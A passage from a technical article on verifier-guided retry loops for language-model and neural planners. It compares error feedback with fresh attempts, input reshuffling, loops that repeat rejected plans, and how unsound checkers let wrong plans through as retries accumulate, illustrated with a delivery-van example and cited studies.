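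A better checker would continue past the first fault where it can. Verma proposes removing the code fence, validating the content inside and building the retry message from the result. About a third of the retry messages in the study reported only a parsing error when the content also broke the schema. With this change, all of them would have included the schema error.

Verma did not test the remedy, and its effect would probably be modest. The model had already seen the length limits in the original prompt. Verma's figures also imply that 214 of Haiku's 475 first attempts had another fault hidden by the code fence, and that retries repaired 190 of these despite the unhelpful first message. A hidden fault usually added a retry or two and only occasionally made the whole run fail. Even clear messages do not guarantee a repair. One GPT-4o-mini run failed although each error in its last three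 attempts stated the exact pattern that an identifier had to follow.

Removing the code fence has a more certain benefit, because the other 261 first attempts would then have passed without any retry.

These results seem to conflict with Gundawar and colleagues' finding that reporting only the first fault is enough. The results probably differ because calendar scheduling has only one kind of constraint, avoiding clashes with people's diaries, so the first clash already gives the model useful feedback. Their loop also allowed ten rounds, which gave the checker more chances to report later faults.

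### Error messages compared with fresh attempts

Verma didn't test retries without the error message, so the 451 repairs don't show that the messages helped. Most of the results above also lack this comparison, and researchers disagree about how much the messages help when the number of attempts is the same.

Stechly and colleagues found that the checker's error messages add little to retrying. They tested GPT-4 on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring the points of a network so that linked points differ, and stacking blocks. A sound checker tested each answer, and the feedback ranged from a detailed explanation to a bare statement that the answer was wrong. Scores improved a lot with the checker, but the amount of feedback often made no difference. Sending the original prompt again, with no record of the failure, kept most of the gain.

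Detailed messages can even do harm. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a tool that asks a language model for statements that remain true throughout a program's loop. The paper reports that adding concrete counterexamples to the prompt did not improve results and often made them worse, especially with smaller models. The suggested reason is that long prompts cause models to lose track of relevant information. The tool instead keeps a compact list of disproved statements.

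*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) is the most careful comparison, and it uses mathematical proofs in Lean. Li and Li tested Qwen3.6-27B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist in proofs. They took hard problems that the two models had already failed once and varied what the prompt said about the failure. Each model had four attempts per problem with each version of the prompt.

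| What the prompt adds to the problem | Solved by Qwen (of 167) | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with the failed proof but no error message | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
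| The same, with the failed proof and another problem's error message | 26 or 27 | 12 or 16 |

Showing the models their own failed proofs lowered their scores the most. It roughly halved Qwen's score compared with the notice alone, and DeepSeek-Prover did even worse. Copying probably caused the drop, since DeepSeek-Prover returned the failed proof unchanged in 61% of its samples and Qwen did so in 17%. When Li and Li showed the models a failed proof of a different theorem instead, the copying almost disappeared and the scores recovered.

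When the failed proof was in the prompt, adding its error message raised Qwen's score from 18 to 40. Error messages from other problems helped much less. But 40 is no better than the 45 Qwen scored from a fresh start, so a study that compared only prompts containing the failed proof would overstate the value of error messages.

Longer runs gave similar results. On 11 problems with up to 64 attempts each, Qwen succeeded 62.8% of the time with fresh attempts and 44.5% with a history of failed proofs and errors, though with so few problems this difference could be due to chance. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 75.3% and 24.5%, a difference too large to be due to chance. Retrying with the history also took more compute, because Qwen's prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens with it, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt.

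*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) reports similar evidence from a search for numerical methods. A checker accepted 55% of a model's programs when the prompt included measurements of earlier proposals, and 17% when it did not. But revising a failed proposal worked no better than starting again. The checker accepted 20 of 42 revised programs and 25 of 55 fresh ones.

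By contrast, Gundawar and colleagues found that listing the faults worked better than a bare rejection on calendar scheduling. Li and Li also mention work by Requena and colleagues, whose proof-writing agent did better with repeated refinement than with repeated single attempts, at lower cost. That agent used frontier models, could search a library of theorems and managed its own record of past attempts, so it was very different from a small model with raw failures in its prompt. Li and Li's results may not apply to the strongest reasoning models, or to planning.

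Much of the disagreement probably arises because some messages give the planner new information and others don't. Qwen gained most on the 50 problems where its failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean, which the error messages pointed out. If B's deadline was left out of the van's instance but the checker had it, a message that B is due by minute 30 would be very useful, since a blind planner could meet the deadline only by luck. If the deadline was already in the prompt, the message only corrects the planner's arithmetic, which a fresh attempt might get right anyway.

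Fresh attempts are enough if the planner makes only occasional mistakes, but if it makes the same mistake every time, only a change to the planner or its input can help, such as adding an error message. A reasonable design therefore starts with a few fresh attempts and then adds messages, leaving out the failed plan if the planner tends to copy it. An engineer can check whether the messages help by comparing them with fresh attempts alone on the same instances, with the same budget of attempts and tokens.

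### Loops that go in circles

The simplest way for an informed loop to get stuck is for the model to return a plan that has already been rejected, which wastes the attempt. At temperature zero, the loop can stay stuck. If the prompt contains only the instance, the latest plan and its faults, the same plan always leads to the same prompt and, apart from rounding effects, the same reply. Once any plan recurs, the loop repeats the same sequence for the rest of the budget. This may be part of why longer histories helped GPT-4o-mini, since each new failure changes the prompt.

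The planner keeps alternating between the van routes A-C-B and B-C-A for a different reason. Each error message is correct, and the planner fixes the reported fault, but each fix causes another fault. Counting broken rules wouldn't reveal the problem, because both routes make exactly one customer late. The mistake is leaving C in the middle, but no message reports this because the van reaches C on time in both routes.

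A wrapper can detect both kinds of repetition by keeping a list of rejected plans. If a plan recurs, the wrapper discards the error messages and restarts with some randomness. In the van example, the loop that starts with A-C-B returns to that plan on the third attempt, and restarting then gives a 90% chance of success within the next two attempts. Over five attempts, the chance of finding no valid plan falls to 1%, compared with 7.8% for blind retries and 10% for error messages without the restart.

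Revisions can also break constraints when the wrapper already has a feasible plan and prompts the model for a better one. Zhang and colleagues compared two stopping rules. When the loop stopped at the first feasible plan, 71.3% of the problems ended with a feasible plan and 50.7% with the shortest possible plan. When the loop continued until it found a shortest plan or ran out of rounds, the share ending with a shortest plan rose to 54.7%, but the share ending with any feasible plan fell to 63.2% because the model broke some working plans while trying to shorten them.

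The wrapper can easily avoid this loss by saving each plan that passes and releasing the best one when the budget runs out. If the dispatcher's planner finds B-A-C and then fails to improve on it in its remaining attempts, the driver still leaves with B-A-C.

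## Reshuffling the input before a retry

A wrapper can also change the planner's input without adding anything about the failed plan. For example, it can list the van's customers in the order C, A, B instead of A, B, C. The problem stays the same, but a language model gets different text and may propose a different route.

### Data diversity and the retry block

The idea comes from research on critical software such as flight control. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1986) pointed out that programs often fail only in special cases, and that many programs can receive the same input in a large number of logically equivalent forms. A program that fails on one form may therefore work on another. Their retry block runs a program and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the block rewrites the input in an equivalent form, a step they called re-expression, and runs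 the same program again. It stops when a result passes or time runs out. A recovery block instead switches to a second program, which developers must also write.

Jim Gray had already noticed that some faults in a commercial system disappeared when it ran the same inputs again, because events happened to occur in a different order. Ammann and Knight proposed making such changes deliberately.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report for NASA, describes Ammann and Knight's pilot experiment. They took seven known faults from a set of student programs that processed radar tracks. Each fault has a failure region, the set of inputs on which it makes the program fail. Ammann and Knight mapped slices of these regions and found them solid, with no working inputs inside at the resolution they used. The regions differed enormously in size. They could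 draw one by testing inputs 0.2 apart, while another needed a spacing of 0.000001. A small change that easily moves an input out of a tiny region may therefore leave it inside a larger one.

Let f be the probability that the program fails on its first run, and let Q be the probability that a re-expressed version of a failing input fails too. Q varies from one failing input to another, so the probability that the first run and n retries all fail is f times the average of Q<sup>n</sup> over failing inputs. The model assumes a perfect acceptance test.

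To re-express an input, Ammann and Knight moved each radar point to a random place on a small circle around it, on the assumption that radar is too imprecise for the shift to matter. They did this 50 times for each failing input to estimate Q, and then used the model to calculate what share of the failures would remain:

| Fault | Radius 0.01, one retry | Radius 0.01, three retries | Radius 0.1, three retries |
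|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.1 | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 90% | 74% | 7% |
| 6.2 | 98% | 94% | 75% |

Re-expression eliminated four faults and barely affected fault 6.2. Larger shifts worked better, but the radar's imprecision limits how large a shift can be. Later retries helped less than the first one suggested they would. If every input that triggered fault 7.1 had the same Q of 0.59, three retries at the smaller radius would have left 21% of the failures, but they left 29%. This is because, as with planners, some inputs are harder to fix than others, in this case those deep inside the failure region.

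The radar programs were deterministic, so a plain retry would have failed every time, and any success after re-expression was a gain. The output of a learned planner such as a language model is random, so a plain retry might succeed, and reshuffling is only worthwhile if it does better than that.

The shifted radar points were also only approximately equivalent to the originals. Approximate equivalence would be risky for the van, because moving B's deadline from 30 to 31 changes which plans are feasible. A planner's reshuffled input usually needs to describe exactly the same problem.

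Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues (2025), in *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance*, restate data diversity in terms of metamorphic relations, a concept from software testing. A metamorphic relation links a function's outputs on different inputs. For example, the sine of −x is minus the sine of x, so a program that fails on x can run on −x instead and flip the sign of the result. The relation supplies both the new input and the way to recover the original answer. The paper's designs run several programs in parallel and decide between the outputs. A planning wrapper doesn't need to compare outputs, because a sound checker can judge a single plan on its own.

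### Equivalent inputs for a planner

For a planner, a re-expression T turns an instance x into an instance T(x) and each plan p for x into a plan T(p) for T(x). The re-expression is legitimate if p is feasible for x exactly when T(p) is feasible for T(x).

The simplest example is shuffling a list whose order doesn't matter, such as the van's customers. Another is renaming the customers, so that A, B and C become stops 7, 2 and 5. A third is rotating or reflecting the map, which leaves all distances unchanged. On the van's straight road, a reflection puts A at −10, B at −20 and C at +10.

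The wrapper then makes each attempt in four steps:

1. It draws a random re-expression and applies it to a copy of the instance.
2. It gives the re-expressed instance to the planner.
3. It translates the plan back into the original names and positions.
4. It runs the checker on the translated plan and the original instance.

Suppose the wrapper shuffles the customers and numbers them, so that C is 1, A is 2 and B is 3. The planner outputs 2-3-1. The wrapper translates this to A-B-C, and the checker tests A-B-C against the original deadlines.

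The last step keeps the release guarantee even if the re-expression is wrong. Suppose a bug shuffles the names and positions but leaves the column of deadlines in its old order. The planner's input now gives C a deadline of 40, A 30 and B 55. The route C-A-B reaches them at minutes 10, 30 and 40, so a checker that used this garbled instance would accept it. A checker that uses the original instance rejects the route because B's deadline there is 30 and the van would arrive ten minutes late.

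The release guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's behavior or its input. A bug in the shuffling or the translation can therefore lower the acceptance rate, but it can't cause the wrapper to release an infeasible plan, so this code needs much less scrutiny than the checker.

The checker needs a copy of the instance that the shuffling code can't modify. Many standard shuffling functions rearrange a list in place, so if the checker later reads the same list, it no longer has the original. If the wrapper also sends error messages to the planner, it has to translate them into the new names, or an error message about B could direct the planner to the wrong customer.

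### When reshuffling can help

Reshuffling makes no difference if the planner already treats equivalent inputs alike. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) defines this property for language models as giving each answer the same probability for every order of the items in the prompt. More generally, a planner respects a re-expression T if it proposes T(p) for T(x) with the same probability as it proposes p for x. When the wrapper translates the plan back, it gets each plan p with the same probability as on a plain retry, so the acceptance rate is also the same.

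Shuffling the list of customers has no effect on many neural routing solvers, because their networks treat the customers as a set, with no information about position in the list. Rotating the map can still change the result, because the networks take coordinates as input and aren't designed to treat a rotated map as the same problem. Shuffling can also change a language model's output, because the model processes its input as a sequence.

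Now suppose the order does matter. Let p<sub>σ</sub> be the acceptance rate when the list is in order σ, and let p̄ be the average of p<sub>σ</sub> over all orders. If the wrapper draws a fresh order for each attempt, every attempt fails with probability 1 − p̄, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p̄)<sup>k</sup>. If the wrapper draws one random order and keeps it, the probability is the average of (1 − p<sub>σ</sub>)<sup>k</sup>. Because (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is convex, as in the earlier comparison of easy and hard instances, Jensen's inequality gives

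average of (1 − p<sub>σ</sub>)<sup>k</sup> ≥ (1 − p̄)<sup>k</sup>.

Reshuffling the input before each attempt never fails more often than using one randomly chosen order for every attempt. The two fail equally often only if there is a single attempt or every order has the same acceptance rate. Reshuffling helps because a retry can replace a bad order with a good one, though it can't make a hard instance easier.

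For example, suppose an instance has two equally likely orders, one with an acceptance rate of 0.8 and one with an acceptance rate of 0:

| Order used | Chance that five attempts all fail |
|---|---|
| One random order, kept throughout | 50% |
| A fresh random order each time | 7.8% |
| The two orders in turn, starting with a random one | 2.4% |
| The good order, if someone knows which it is | 0.03% |

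Alternating between the two orders works better than reshuffling at random because an order that has just failed is more likely to be the bad one. After one failure, the chance that the wrapper used the bad order is five in six. Its next attempt succeeds 13% of the time if it keeps that order, 40% if it reshuffles at random and 67% if it switches to the other order. The choice between alternating and reshuffling hardly matters for long lists, because ten customers can be ordered in 3.6 million ways and a random shuffle almost never repeats an order.

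The example is extreme. If the two acceptance rates were 0.5 and 0.3, five attempts would all fail 10.0% of the time if the order were kept and 7.8% of the time if the input were reshuffled before each retry. With two attempts, reshuffling reduces the failure probability by exactly the variance of p<sub>σ</sub>, which is 0.16 in the extreme example and 0.01 in the milder one. Reshuffling therefore helps little unless the acceptance rate varies a lot between orders of the same instance.

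The inequality also compares fresh shuffles with a randomly chosen order, which the original order may not be. A dispatcher's list might run from the earliest deadline to the latest, which could make the problem easier for a language model. If the original order had an acceptance rate of 0.4 and shuffled orders averaged 0.2, five attempts in the original order would all fail 7.8% of the time, and five attempts with fresh shuffles would all fail 33% of the time. Using the original order for the first attempt or two is therefore sensible.

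The last row of the table shows how much a good order would help, but there is no general way to find one. According to *Towards Order Fairness*, earlier research found no order that was best across models or tasks. An engineer can still compare a few natural orders, such as by deadline or by distance, on instances from the actual application.

### How much order matters to language models

In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the order of premises affects a model's reasoning. Stronger models have since become less sensitive to the order, but it still affects them.

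In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models that accept both text and images. They asked each question six times, changing only the order of the answer options, passages, documents or images. On average, the models gave more than one answer to between 24% and 50% of questions, depending on what was shuffled. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on 13.4%.

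Some of these changes are not caused by reordering, because hosted models can vary their answers even at temperature zero. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this variation by also giving two Gemini models the input in the same order six times. On one set of medical image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 10% when it varied. On medical questions with text passages, the figures were 11% and 20%, so more than half of the changes might have occurred without shuffling. The comparison was unstable at temperatures of 0.7 and above. Many wrappers sample at these temperatures, so their retries already vary considerably without reshuffling.

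*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports much larger effects when a model processes many items in one prompt. In every model tested, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements, and in two models by about 90. But the researchers chose these arrangements deliberately, for example by placing the items with the most common label first or in the middle, and a random shuffle of a long list would rarely produce such an uneven order.

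The closest evidence for planning comes from Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*. They wrote scheduling problems in English, such as job-shop scheduling and nurse rostering, and asked 13 models for complete schedules. On 470 problems, they compared a plain version with a version that changed only the order of the constraints, and measured the number of broken hard constraints per assignment. In five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this rate changed by more than the noise level. Rewording the problems or changing their theme had less effect.

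Sharma and Sharma estimated the noise level by shuffling the same problems again with different random seeds, so it already includes the effect of replacing one shuffled order with another, which is what a reshuffled retry does. Their test shows that the original order gives different results from shuffled ones in five models, but it doesn't establish that order is irrelevant in the other eight. For Llama 4 Maverick, the typical change between two shuffles was 0.075 violations per assignment, compared with 0.116 between the plain version and a shuffle. Some of the change between shuffles may come from the models' own randomness, which can't be separated out because no run repeated the same text.

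The strongest model, GPT-5.5, was the least sensitive to shuffling, which left its violation rate unchanged on at least three quarters of the problems. But when Sharma and Sharma also changed the themes and wording, the share of problems for which GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule fell from 84.0% to 61.5%.

These figures don't show how often a shuffle turns an infeasible schedule into a feasible one. A shuffle that cuts the number of broken constraints from thirty to ten still leaves a schedule that the checker rejects. Each model also gave only one answer per version, so there were no retries to compare.

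*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested models on up to a dozen constraints in random order and found that a constraint's position in the list explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether the model satisfied it. This rules out a general tendency to neglect, say, the last constraint, but reshuffling could still help, because it depends only on how much order matters within an instance. If one order suits half the instances and another suits the rest, order can have a large effect on each instance even though the average effect of position is zero.

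For a wrapper with a sound checker, the useful figure is the share of instances the planner solves in *at least one* input order. Researchers who want consistent models measure other things. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports average accuracy over different orders and the share of questions a model answers correctly in *every* order.

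### Evidence from repeated attempts

The best result for re-expression comes from MatNet, a neural solver for routes where the distance from one city to another can differ from the distance back (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2021, *Matrix Encoding Networks for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*). MatNet reads a table of distances and labels the cities with vectors drawn in random order. Drawing new labels amounts to renaming the cities, so the network processes the same table differently.

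On 10,000 problems with 100 cities, 128 runs with new labels each time gave tours averaging 0.93% longer than the reference solutions. With the same labels throughout, tours were 1.89% longer after 128 runs and 1.58% longer after 1,280. The 128 relabelled runs took about an hour for the whole set, compared with six hours for the 1,280 runs with unchanged labels.

This is strong evidence that plain sampling can get stuck in a narrow range of solutions and that an equivalent input can get it out. But it concerns only tour quality. The network can't choose a city twice, so every tour it produces is valid and there are no infeasible plans to fix.

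Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, report feasibility as well. UCPO is a method for training neural solvers to prefer feasible routes. At test time, the solver can plan on eight versions of the map: the original, three rotations and four reflections. The researchers compared this with using the original map alone, on 50-stop tours with time windows:

| Test set, with 50 sampled routes | Map versions | Instances with no feasible route | Extra length of feasible routes |
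|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1 | 0.08% | 3.08% |
| Medium | 8 | 0.08% | 1.86% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.32% | 0.98% |
| Hard | 8 | 1.32% | 0.55% |

The extra length is measured against a strong conventional solver. The eight versions improved the routes but did not change feasibility, and the same was true with 25 and with 100 sampled routes. The paper's text nevertheless says that the extra versions also improve feasibility.

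The identical rates are suspicious because eight versions of the map give the solver eight times as many chances. At least a few of the 132 unsolved hard instances should get a feasible route, even if rotation has no special benefit. Perhaps Fang and colleagues counted feasibility only on the original map, in which case the comparison doesn't show whether re-expressing the map restores feasibility. The other possibility is that the solver fails on the same instances on every version of the map. Either way, the results don't support using rotation to find feasible routes when the solver's first attempt fails.

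In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that varying a language model's prompt between attempts reduces the share of problems that remain unsolved after many attempts. This holds if the changes make a real difference to the chance of success and no version of the prompt is much worse than the original. Part of the gain comes from problems that the original prompt would never solve, like the instance whose acceptance rate is zero in one order and 0.8 in the other.

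In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini made 100 attempts at each problem. With an unchanged prompt, it solved 90.9% of the programming problems, 73% of the mathematics problems and 78.5% of the general reasoning questions. When each prompt included an idea for solving the problem, drawn from a pool written by four models, the figures rose to 95.1%, 79% and 87%.

Adding an idea gives the model new information, some of it from other models, so it isn't a re-expression. Wang and colleagues also tried changes that were closer to equivalent. Rephrasing the question helped less than adding relevant ideas. Repeating it word for word or adding irrelevant text didn't help at all, so changing the prompt isn't enough by itself. With lines from a nonsense poem in the prompt, the model solved 81.6% of another set of programming problems, compared with 82.1% without them.

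The gains also disappeared when the final answer was the most common one instead of a correct one. Varied prompts produce more varied answers, which is useful only if something can recognise a good one, as a wrapper with a sound checker can.

### A direct test

No published experiment seems to test whether reshuffling the input before a retry, for example by changing the order of a list of customers, restores feasibility more often than a plain retry. Existing studies show that input order can change a language model's output, that relabelling can improve a routing solver's tours, and that varying the prompt can increase the number of problems solved.

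A clean experiment would use the same planner, temperature, checker and number of attempts on the same instances, and vary only the order of the input:

- the original order on every attempt
- one random order for each instance, kept for every attempt
- a fresh random order on every attempt

Keeping one random order across retries and drawing a fresh one each time give the same expected success on the first attempt, so any later difference must come from reshuffling. Comparing both with the original order shows whether shuffling lowers the success rate. The result to report is the share of instances still without an accepted plan after each attempt. A conventional solver should first confirm that every instance has a feasible plan, because impossible instances fail in all three conditions and obscure the differences.

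A fair test compares reshuffling with plain retries at the temperature where plain retries work best. At temperature zero, plain retries do so badly that reshuffling would look very good by comparison.

An engineer can get an early indication with less work by measuring how much the acceptance rate varies between orders, for example by having the planner make ten attempts at an instance in each of ten orders. Some of the variation will be chance. Even if the true acceptance rate were 0.4 in every order, the ten measured rates would have a variance of about 0.024, more than twice the real variance of 0.01 in the milder example above. The engineer has to subtract this chance variance and average the remainder over many instances. If that average is small, reshuffling isn't worth building.

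### When reshuffling fails

The order of a list can matter even when the list looks unordered. In a job-shop problem, each job is a series of operations that must happen in sequence, so Sharma and Sharma kept that sequence when they shuffled the rest. Text can also refer to positions, as in "the second customer" or "same address as above". Paruchuri and colleagues excluded 52 of the 70 questions in one set of image puzzles from their main analysis because the questions or answers mentioned an image's position.

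The checker catches any hard constraints broken after a reshuffle, but it can't recover information that existed only in the input's order. If a dispatcher lists the most important customers first and no rule records this, shuffling erases their priority, and the checker may accept a plan that leaves the most important customer until last. The safe approach is to write each customer's priority next to their name before shuffling.

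Names can carry useful information too. Renaming does not change the logic of the problem, but DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' block-stacking tests when arbitrary symbols replaced the usual names. A wrapper that renames customers on every retry could easily lower the acceptance rate, so it is better to replace names with equally natural ones than with codes.

Reshuffling also can't correct a fault that doesn't depend on the input order. If the van's planner favours C-A-B because it is the shortest drive, the acceptance rate stays at 0.4 however the wrapper arranges the customers. Error messages or a second planner are more likely to help then. If the instance has no feasible plan, as when the van has fuel for only 45 minutes, the acceptance rate is zero for every input order, and reshuffling only uses up the retry budget.

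Changing the input can also require extra computation. MatNet processes the distance table once and reuses the result for all its plain samples, but it has to process the table again for each new set of labels, so 128 relabelled runs took about an hour, compared with 37 minutes for 128 plain ones. Many language-model servers similarly reuse their computation for the opening part of a repeated prompt. Putting the fixed instructions first and the shuffled list last still avoids most of the repeated computation.

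Random shuffles make failures harder to reproduce unless the wrapper logs them. Paruchuri and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing all their orders before the tests and reusing them for every model. A wrapper can generate each order from a seed based on the instance and the attempt number, but it should also log the order, because a software update can change the shuffle that a seed produces. Without that record, an engineer who finds the output 2-3-1 in the log can't tell which of the six routes the planner proposed.

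## Retries when the checker makes mistakes

With a sound checker, a failed attempt only wastes time. Language-model judges are not sound, and neither are unit tests, which try a program on only a few inputs. With these checkers, each retry may release either a correct plan or a wrong one.

### The ceiling on correct plans

In this section, p is the chance that a proposal is correct, whether or not it passes the check. A correct plan passes with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

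- The wrapper releases a correct plan, with probability a = tp.
- The wrapper releases a wrong plan, with probability f(1 − p).
- The checker rejects the plan, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + f(1 − p) is the acceptance rate.

The wrapper releases a correct plan on attempt k if the checker rejects the first k − 1 plans and then passes a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)<sup>k−1</sup>a. Adding this up over N attempts gives a geometric series:

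a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)<sup>N−1</sup> = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the wrapper releases a plan within N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the share of released plans that are correct. It doesn't depend on N, so the chance of releasing a correct plan can't exceed a/s, however many retries are allowed.

Suppose p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.05. Then a = 0.1, s = 0.145 and the ceiling is 69%:

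| Attempts allowed | Correct plan released | Wrong plan released | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 69% | 31% | 0% |

Because nine out of ten proposals are wrong, a false-accept probability f of 5% lets through 4.5 wrong plans for every 10 correct ones. Raising the ceiling to 99% would require f to be about 0.1%.

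The ceiling can also be written as 1/(1 + (f/t)(1 − p)/p), so it depends on the ratio of f to t. False rejects therefore lower the ceiling by reducing t, whereas with a sound checker they only use up attempts. If the checker in the example rejected half of the correct plans, the ceiling would fall from 69% to 53%.

Even with a deterministic checker, f depends on which wrong plans the planner tends to propose. In the earlier example where someone mistyped B's deadline as 40, C-A-B is the only infeasible order that passes. It makes up five sixths of the planner's wrong proposals, so f is 0.83 and 44% of released plans are correct. With the same checker, a planner that picked one of the six orders at random would propose C-A-B in a quarter of its wrong plans, so f would be 0.25 and 67% of released plans would be correct.

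With a single attempt, the formula reduces to tp, which is at most p. Adding a check to a single attempt therefore cannot raise the chance of delivering a correct plan, and it lowers that chance if the checker sometimes rejects correct plans. Iyengar measured this on real software bugs, using a language model to judge each proposed fix. Without the judge, 32.5% of single attempts fixed the bug. When the wrapper released only fixes that the judge rated at least 50% likely to work, the figure fell to 25.1%, so the judge had rejected almost a quarter of the correct fixes.

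This measure treats a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad. If releasing a wrong plan is much worse than releasing none, as it is with hard constraints, the check may still be worth the lost deliveries.

### Why retries can make released plans worse

On a single instance, the share of released plans that are correct is a/s, regardless of how many attempts the wrapper makes. Across a mix of easy and hard instances, that share falls as the retry budget grows.

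Suppose half the instances have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.01, with t = 1 and f = 0.05 for all of them:

| Attempts allowed | Correct plan released | Wrong plan released | No plan | Share of released plans that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.7% | 51.8% | 94% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 11.3% | 36.8% | 82% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 73% |
| 50 | 57.7% | 39.9% | 2.3% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 58.1% | 41.9% | 0% | 58% |

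Nearly all the easy instances get a correct plan within one or two attempts. Almost all the remaining instances are hard, and on these each attempt is about five times as likely to produce a wrong plan that passes the checker as a correct plan. Most hard instances end in a refusal if the wrapper allows only one attempt, but with unlimited attempts they all end in a release, and five out of six of those releases are wrong. Going from one attempt to unlimited attempts adds about 13 correct plans and 39 wrong ones per 100 instances.

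In this mixture, an accepted plan is therefore less likely to be correct the more attempts it took. Of the plans accepted on the first attempt, 94% are correct, compared with 67% on the second, 28% on the third and 18% on the fourth.

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues found this effect in programs written by language models. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and a later version with many more tests. They treated the original tests as the checker and the extended ones as the truth. When they allowed more attempts, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong. The increase was steep for some models and gradual for others. One wrongly accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted every number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

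They also calculated the best limit on attempts when releasing a wrong program does harm. If that harm is c times the benefit of a correct program, a release is worthwhile only when the program is correct with probability above c/(1 + c). For c = 4 this threshold is 80%, so in the mixture above the wrapper should stop after one attempt. If c is above about 17, it shouldn't release even a plan that passes on the first attempt. On HumanEval with c = 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models they plotted, even though they treated computation as free.

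In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answer each mathematics problem up to eight times, and a program compared its final answers with a stored one. Three mathematicians then examined 300 accepted answers, 100 from each of three groups based on which attempt passed first, without knowing which group an answer came from. They rejected 28% of the answers when the first pass came on the first or second attempt, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth.

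These percentages probably include correct answers with unsound reasoning, so they overstate how often the final answer was wrong. With 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be due to chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be explained that way.

The mixture effect also complicates the earlier advice to share a retry budget between instances. Moving unused attempts to the hard instances makes sense with a sound checker, but with an unsound one, those are the instances where an accepted plan is most likely to be wrong. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated shared budgets by replaying stored answers to mathematics and programming problems that the models rarely solved. Using another model's past results to choose the next problem solved up to 14 percentage points more of them than taking turns. About 40% of this gain disappeared when f was 2%, and almost all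 of it when f was 5%. At 5%, a problem the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of having a wrong answer accepted within 16 attempts.

Bae also tested learned checkers called reward models, which score an answer instead of running it through a test. The passing score let through either 1% or 5% of wrong answers. On hard problems, the checkers accepted more wrong answers than correct ones in six of eight combinations of checker, threshold and problem set. An f of 1% didn't help much because t was also very low. On difficult science questions, for example, one checker passed 1% of wrong answers but only 3% of correct ones.

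### Better planners make errors that are harder to catch

In October 2026, Iyengar measured f on HumanEval for 17 models, again using the extended tests as the truth. f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, the strongest of the 17. The models ranked almost the same by f as by ability. Ten models on a second set of programming tasks showed the same pattern. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, while a strong model's wrong programs fail only in unusual cases that the original tests don't cover.

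This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models produce more false accepts, but the two results measure different things. Iyengar's f is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, while Stroebl's main measure is the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak planner has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, and a strong one has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31. The strong planner's wrong plans are about 20 times as likely to pass, but it makes so few that only 3% of its accepted plans are wrong, compared with 12% for the weak planner.

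On HumanEval, the gain in p outweighed the rise in f, but this won't always happen. If a new planner raised p from 0.5 to 0.7 and f from 1.5% to 31%, the share of wrong plans among those released would rise from 1.5% to 12%. The acceptance rate would also rise, which would make the upgrade look successful.

Adjusting the passing score can correct for this, but only with checkers that give a score rather than a plain pass or fail. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes using 19 reward models. At a fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9, about what chance would give.

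### Judges that share blind spots

The errors of language-model judges are far from independent, so adding more judges reduces f less than it would if they were. If two checkers make independent errors and each passes 5% of wrong plans, only 0.25% of wrong plans pass both.

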